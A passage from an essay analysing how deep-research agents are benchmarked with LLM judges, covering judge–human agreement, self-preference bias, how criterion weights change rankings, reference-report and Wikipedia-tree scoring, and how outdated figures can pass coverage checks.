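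Agreement was lower in a stricter test in *RubricAtlas*, which has grading criteria for Chinese financial research. The first author judged 300 yes-or-no items without seeing the LLM judges' decisions, and agreed with one judge on 74.3% of them and with the other on 71.7%. Agreement on ordinary items is probably higher, because this sample contained extra items on which the judges disagreed.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on a wider range of long texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens. They used seven models, one of them in two modes, and varied what the judge received besides the query and the text. Accuracy was mostly the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the same text as human experts. It averaged 56.4% across all 32 combinations of judge and input, with a high of 67.4%. Guessing would give about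 50% on many of the tasks.

Two of the datasets consist of deep research reports. One has 200 Chinese reports in plain text from DeepResearch Bench, and the other has 640 reports in their original document format. Averaged over the eight judges, the accuracy was:

| The judge also receives | Plain-text reports | Formatted reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 41.8% |
| A reference | 62.7% | 42.1% |
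| A rubric | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| Both | 70.3% | 46.6% |

Rubrics helped more than references did, which supports DeepEval's use of checklists. But even with a rubric, the judges often disagreed with experts about which report was better. These figures suggest that a judge can be right about most individual items and still be unreliable about overall quality. They don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' figures, because choosing between two whole reports is harder than answering one yes-or-no question.

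One failure that Chen and colleagues describe involves a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but covered the orientation in only a few sentences. The judge gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

### Judges that grade their own reports

Wang and colleagues could check whether GPT-5, which both judged the reports and took the test, favored its own reports by comparing the two judges:

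bias = (G_own − M_own) − (G_other − M_other),

where G is GPT-5's average score, M is Gemini's, "own" refers to systems that run on GPT-5, and "other" refers to the rest. Suppose GPT-5 gives its own systems 75 and the others 68, while Gemini gives them 72 and 67. The bias is then 3 − 1 = 2 points. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of one judge being more generous to everyone. A positive result could still mean that Gemini is too harsh on a competitor, so a third judge from another company would help.

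Wang and colleagues publish only the average of the two judges' scores, so readers can't do this calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own reports and had the lowest average of the 17 systems (61.6), so being a judge didn't guarantee a good score.

### What the 2025 results show about the scoring

The systems that Wang and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the scores still show how much the ranking depends on the choice of criteria. The overall average weights coverage, presentation, consistency and citation association equally, and leaves out depth and citation accuracy. Open Deep Research had the highest average, 73.7, although Grok-4 Heavy scored far higher on coverage (89.3 against 65.3).

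If coverage has weight w and the other three criteria share the rest equally, a system's score is

w × coverage + (1 − w) × (average of the other three).

The winner changes twice as w increases:

| Weight of coverage | Open Deep Research | GPT-5 with web search | Grok-4 Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | **73.7** | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| 30% | 73.1 | **73.8** | 73.5 |
| 40% | 72.0 | 75.1 | **75.7** |

Of the four criteria, only coverage has questions written for the individual query. A user who cares most about getting everything they asked for would reasonably give coverage 40% of the weight, and would then choose a different agent.

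Open Deep Research and DeerFlow+ both run on GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5 searching by itself, they scored 8 to 12 points higher on citation association and 7 to 9 points higher on presentation, but 18 to 22 points lower on coverage. Wang and colleagues think these systems retrieved more pages than they could hold in memory and lost important material when they compressed it. The detailed queries made this loss visible. With a vague query and a short checklist, the two systems' reports might have seemed better than GPT-5's because they were better presented.

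The systems rank differently again on depth. Wang and colleagues write that Grok-4 Heavy barely outperformed Open Deep Research, but also that only DeerFlow+ and Gemini Deep Research did better than Open Deep Research. Their project page supports the second statement. It lists win rates against Open Deep Research of 63.3% for DeerFlow+, 55.2% for Gemini Deep Research and 6.1% for Grok-4 Heavy, so Grok-4 Heavy lost almost every comparison of depth despite covering the most.

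User votes might show which of these criteria matter most to people. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.47 between LiveResearchBench scores and Search Arena ratings, which are based on human votes. However, only four systems appeared in both, so the correlation is very weak evidence against the benchmark. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect reversal would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and −0.47 is far from a perfect reversal.

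### A later run with a different scorer

*OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2026) reports LiveResearchBench scores for newer models. GPT 5.4 scored 96.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.0. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model run on the researchers' own hardware, scored 90.5. Agents appear to have nearly mastered the benchmark.

But these numbers may not measure coverage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that they used DeepEval's checklists, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. OpenJarvis's *liveresearch* documentation page describes a different method, in which the judge rates comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Under this method, a report counts as correct if its weighted rating is at least half of the maximum, so a score of 96.2 would mean that 96.2% of the reports reached that threshold.

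The scores fit this explanation. Those for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correspond to 72, 77 and 74 passes out of 80. The public dataset has 80 queries, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues list 100 tasks. This evidence is only circumstantial, but it is a good reason not to compare GPT 5.4's 96.2 with Grok-4 Heavy's 89.3. To compare systems from different years, researchers would need to grade both sets of reports with the same method and judge.

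### How an outdated figure can pass

Suppose an agent answers the electric vehicle query in December 2026 and labels the 2025 sales figure as 2026. The first checklist item is whether the report provides US data for the current year. The coverage judge has the query, the checklist and the report, but no sources. Wang and colleagues instruct it to fail incorrect information, but it can check the number only against its training data, which probably ends before most of the year's sales took place. A number labeled 2026 will therefore usually pass.

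The judges for consistency and citation association will probably miss the mistake, because Wang and colleagues tell them to ignore factual accuracy, and the figure has a citation and contradicts nothing else in the report.

An agent that explains that the 2026 figure isn't available yet and gives the 2025 figure, correctly labeled, fails the item, because a report gets no credit for stating that information is missing. This rule makes sense when an agent gives up too easily, but for time-sensitive queries it can give a higher score to an agent that puts the wrong year on a number than to one that labels it correctly.

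The citation check is the only part of DeepEval that could catch the error, and how well it works depends on what went wrong:

- **Wrong year:** the cited page gives the number for 2025. The check should catch this, because the page doesn't support the claim.
- **Forecast presented as a result:** the cited page is from January and predicts sales for 2026. The check catches this only if the judge notices the difference between predicted and actual sales.
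- **Replaced figure:** the cited page gives an estimate from May, and a better one appeared in November. The check passes, because the page does support the claim.

In the third case, the judge would have to search for a newer page, which isn't one of the three steps.

Wang and colleagues also ran the check on only three systems and two types of task. The average number of errors per report was:

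| System | Wide information search | Market analysis | Unsupported claims in market analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 19.2 | 65.0 | 43.8 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | 47.0 | 74.2 | 61.5 |
| Open Deep Research | 29.9 | 91.9 | 68.4 |

Market analysis, which depends heavily on recent figures, produced more errors for all three. In their text, Wang and colleagues describe the 91.9 errors as unsupported claims, but their table shows that this number includes broken and irrelevant links. Open Deep Research had the most errors in market analysis, even though it scored well for attaching citations to its claims. The counts are not adjusted for length. If a claim cites five pages and none supports it, that counts as five errors, so an agent that cites more has more chances to be wrong.

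Du and colleagues' results on DeepResearch Bench show this effect. Perplexity's agent had higher citation accuracy than Gemini Deep Research, at 90.2% compared with 81.4%. But Gemini's reports averaged about 111 supported citations, and Perplexity's only 31. These figures imply roughly 25 unsupported citations per report for Gemini and three for Perplexity. A simple error count would therefore favor Perplexity, even though Gemini's reports contained far more claims that readers could verify.

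Judges can also be out of date. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released. The response mostly described an older way of streaming messages. The judge treated the two as the same and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. A checklist item that named Streamable HTTP might not have helped, because the judge treated the response as covering it.

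### Comparing with a reference report

Another way to score a report is to compare it with a good report on the same query. DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.) does this with references chosen from reports that Gemini Deep Research had written by April 2025. The references score 50, and in the first results Gemini Deep Research came closest with 48.9, followed by OpenAI's agent with 47.0. Gemini may have been the best agent, but it also benefited from being compared with references in its own style.

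Time-sensitive queries create a further problem because their references go out of date. A report from December 2026 should contain figures that a reference from April 2025 couldn't have. A judge without other sources may count the new figures as an improvement or as a mistake. Replacing the references for every test would solve this, but then a score of 50 would mean something different each time.

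The choice of reference also affects the ranking, as *RubricAtlas* shows with reports by human experts. Its criteria come from 3,079 reports on the Chinese market that 64 institutions published in 2026. A language model sorted these into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. For each type, it extracted the questions that experts repeatedly address, such as which capabilities give a company an advantage over competitors and whether that advantage can last. A report answers this question fully only if it names competitors and compares them using the same measures. It earns no credit for the comparison if it uses an industry average instead.

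The overall score is a weighted average,

score = 100 × Σ w_q T_q / Σ w_q,

where T_q is how completely the report answers question q, from 0 to 1. The weight w_q is 10 if most of the expert reports address the question and 20 if fewer do, because the less common questions tend to require deeper analysis.

On average, a single expert report addressed only about half of the questions for its type (the median across types was 54%). *RubricAtlas* then scored ten agents again, using only the questions found in the one expert report on which each task was based. Their scores rose by an average of 10.5 points, and their ranking changed. To measure the change, it used Kendall's τ, which compares how two rankings order each pair of agents:

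τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

The result was 0.60, which means that about nine of the 45 pairs among the ten agents switched order. Randomly chosen sets with the same number of questions gave 0.81, or about four pairs. Having fewer questions therefore explains only part of the change, and the rest depends on which questions the expert asked.

Combining several experts' reports makes the ranking more stable. τ was 0.79 with three randomly chosen reports per type and 0.95 with ten. This is a strong reason not to rely on a single reference, at least in finance. The experiments selected questions from an existing set instead of writing new criteria from each report, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other benchmarks.

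Scoring against criteria suits changing content better than scoring against a reference report. The criteria specify what to analyze, not what to conclude, so a requirement to compare a company with its competitors will still be valid next year. But neither LLM judge had access to the web, and *RubricAtlas* does not check whether the facts are correct, so a comparison based on old figures would score as well as one based on new figures.

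It also puts less into the query than Wang and colleagues would. The query doesn't list the required analyses, so an agent can lose points for omitting a comparison that nobody requested. In LiveResearchBench, that would count as scope creep. The argument for grading this way is that a professional analyst would know to include the comparison, and recognizing what a good report needs is part of the job. That argument is convincing for financial research, where experts share conventions, but less so for a question about whether social media is good for society.

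### Comparing with Wikipedia

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sacrifice up-to-date content to measure coverage in more detail. They build a tree of related subjects by following links from a Wikipedia article for up to three steps. Each task uses ten main branches of a tree. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a broad research question about them and turns every link into a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the report covers the relationship between two subjects. The 144 tasks have 44,102 criteria, about 306 each, compared with around seven per query in LiveResearchBench.

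With a tree, graders can measure breadth and depth separately. Suppose two reports each satisfy six criteria. One mentions six different branches once, and the other follows two branches for three steps each. A simple checklist would give them the same score, but the first has more breadth and the second more depth. (Depth here means how far a report follows a line of knowledge. In DeepEval it means the quality of the analysis.) For depth, a missing link in the middle of a chain also reduces the credit for everything after it. The overall score for a task with breadth B and depth D is

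S = √(B × D),

so an agent can't make up for very low breadth with high depth. If B = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the score is 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

Claude Opus 5 came first among 16 agents with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%. The scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but a better report might not always score higher. The criteria cover only ten of the about 50 branches in the full tree, and the question doesn't specify which ten. An agent that writes about other relevant branches gets no credit for them. The writers try to reduce this problem by choosing branches that fit a common theme and basing the question on it.

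Scores also depend on the sources an agent uses. Huang and colleagues tested seven models with a stored copy of Wikipedia from July 2026 instead of the live web. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% this way and 36.5% with its own web search. The two setups also plan their research differently, so the source may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that reads only Wikipedia has an advantage when all the criteria come from Wikipedia.

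Like other stored collections, the copy makes runs easier to repeat but can't be used to test whether an agent finds current information. The criteria stay valid for a long time because they concern established relationships between subjects.

### Grading currency directly

None of these methods checks whether a report contains the latest figures. The most direct solution is for people to look up the answers to the time-sensitive items on the day of the test. For each item, they would record the latest value, its date, its source and an acceptable margin. The currency score would be

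currency = (time-sensitive items with the latest available value) / (all time-sensitive items).

This resembles Java and colleagues' method of comparing an agent's claims with a list of correct ones, but here the list would need updating for every test. If a third of LiveResearchBench's checklist items are time-sensitive and each takes ten minutes to look up, updating the list for 100 queries would take about 38 hours per test. That is small compared with the 1,500 hours that went into the benchmark.

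A third scoring category for old but correctly dated values would also be useful, because an agent that reports last year's figure with its date has made a smaller mistake than one that presents it as current.

Researchers can test whether a judge detects outdated figures even before they have such a list. They could take a good report, replace this year's figures with last year's, leave the labels unchanged and grade it again. If the score stays the same, the judge is not checking whether figures are current. *RubricAtlas* used a similar method to test how its judges responded to missing content. Deleting the passages that answered a question lowered the average score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Adding irrelevant text had no detectable effect.

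Some items will still have no single latest value. Two research firms can publish different estimates of the electric vehicle market in the same week if one counts plug-in hybrids and the other doesn't. The graders would then have to accept both figures, as long as the report explains what each one includes, or the query would have to define the market.
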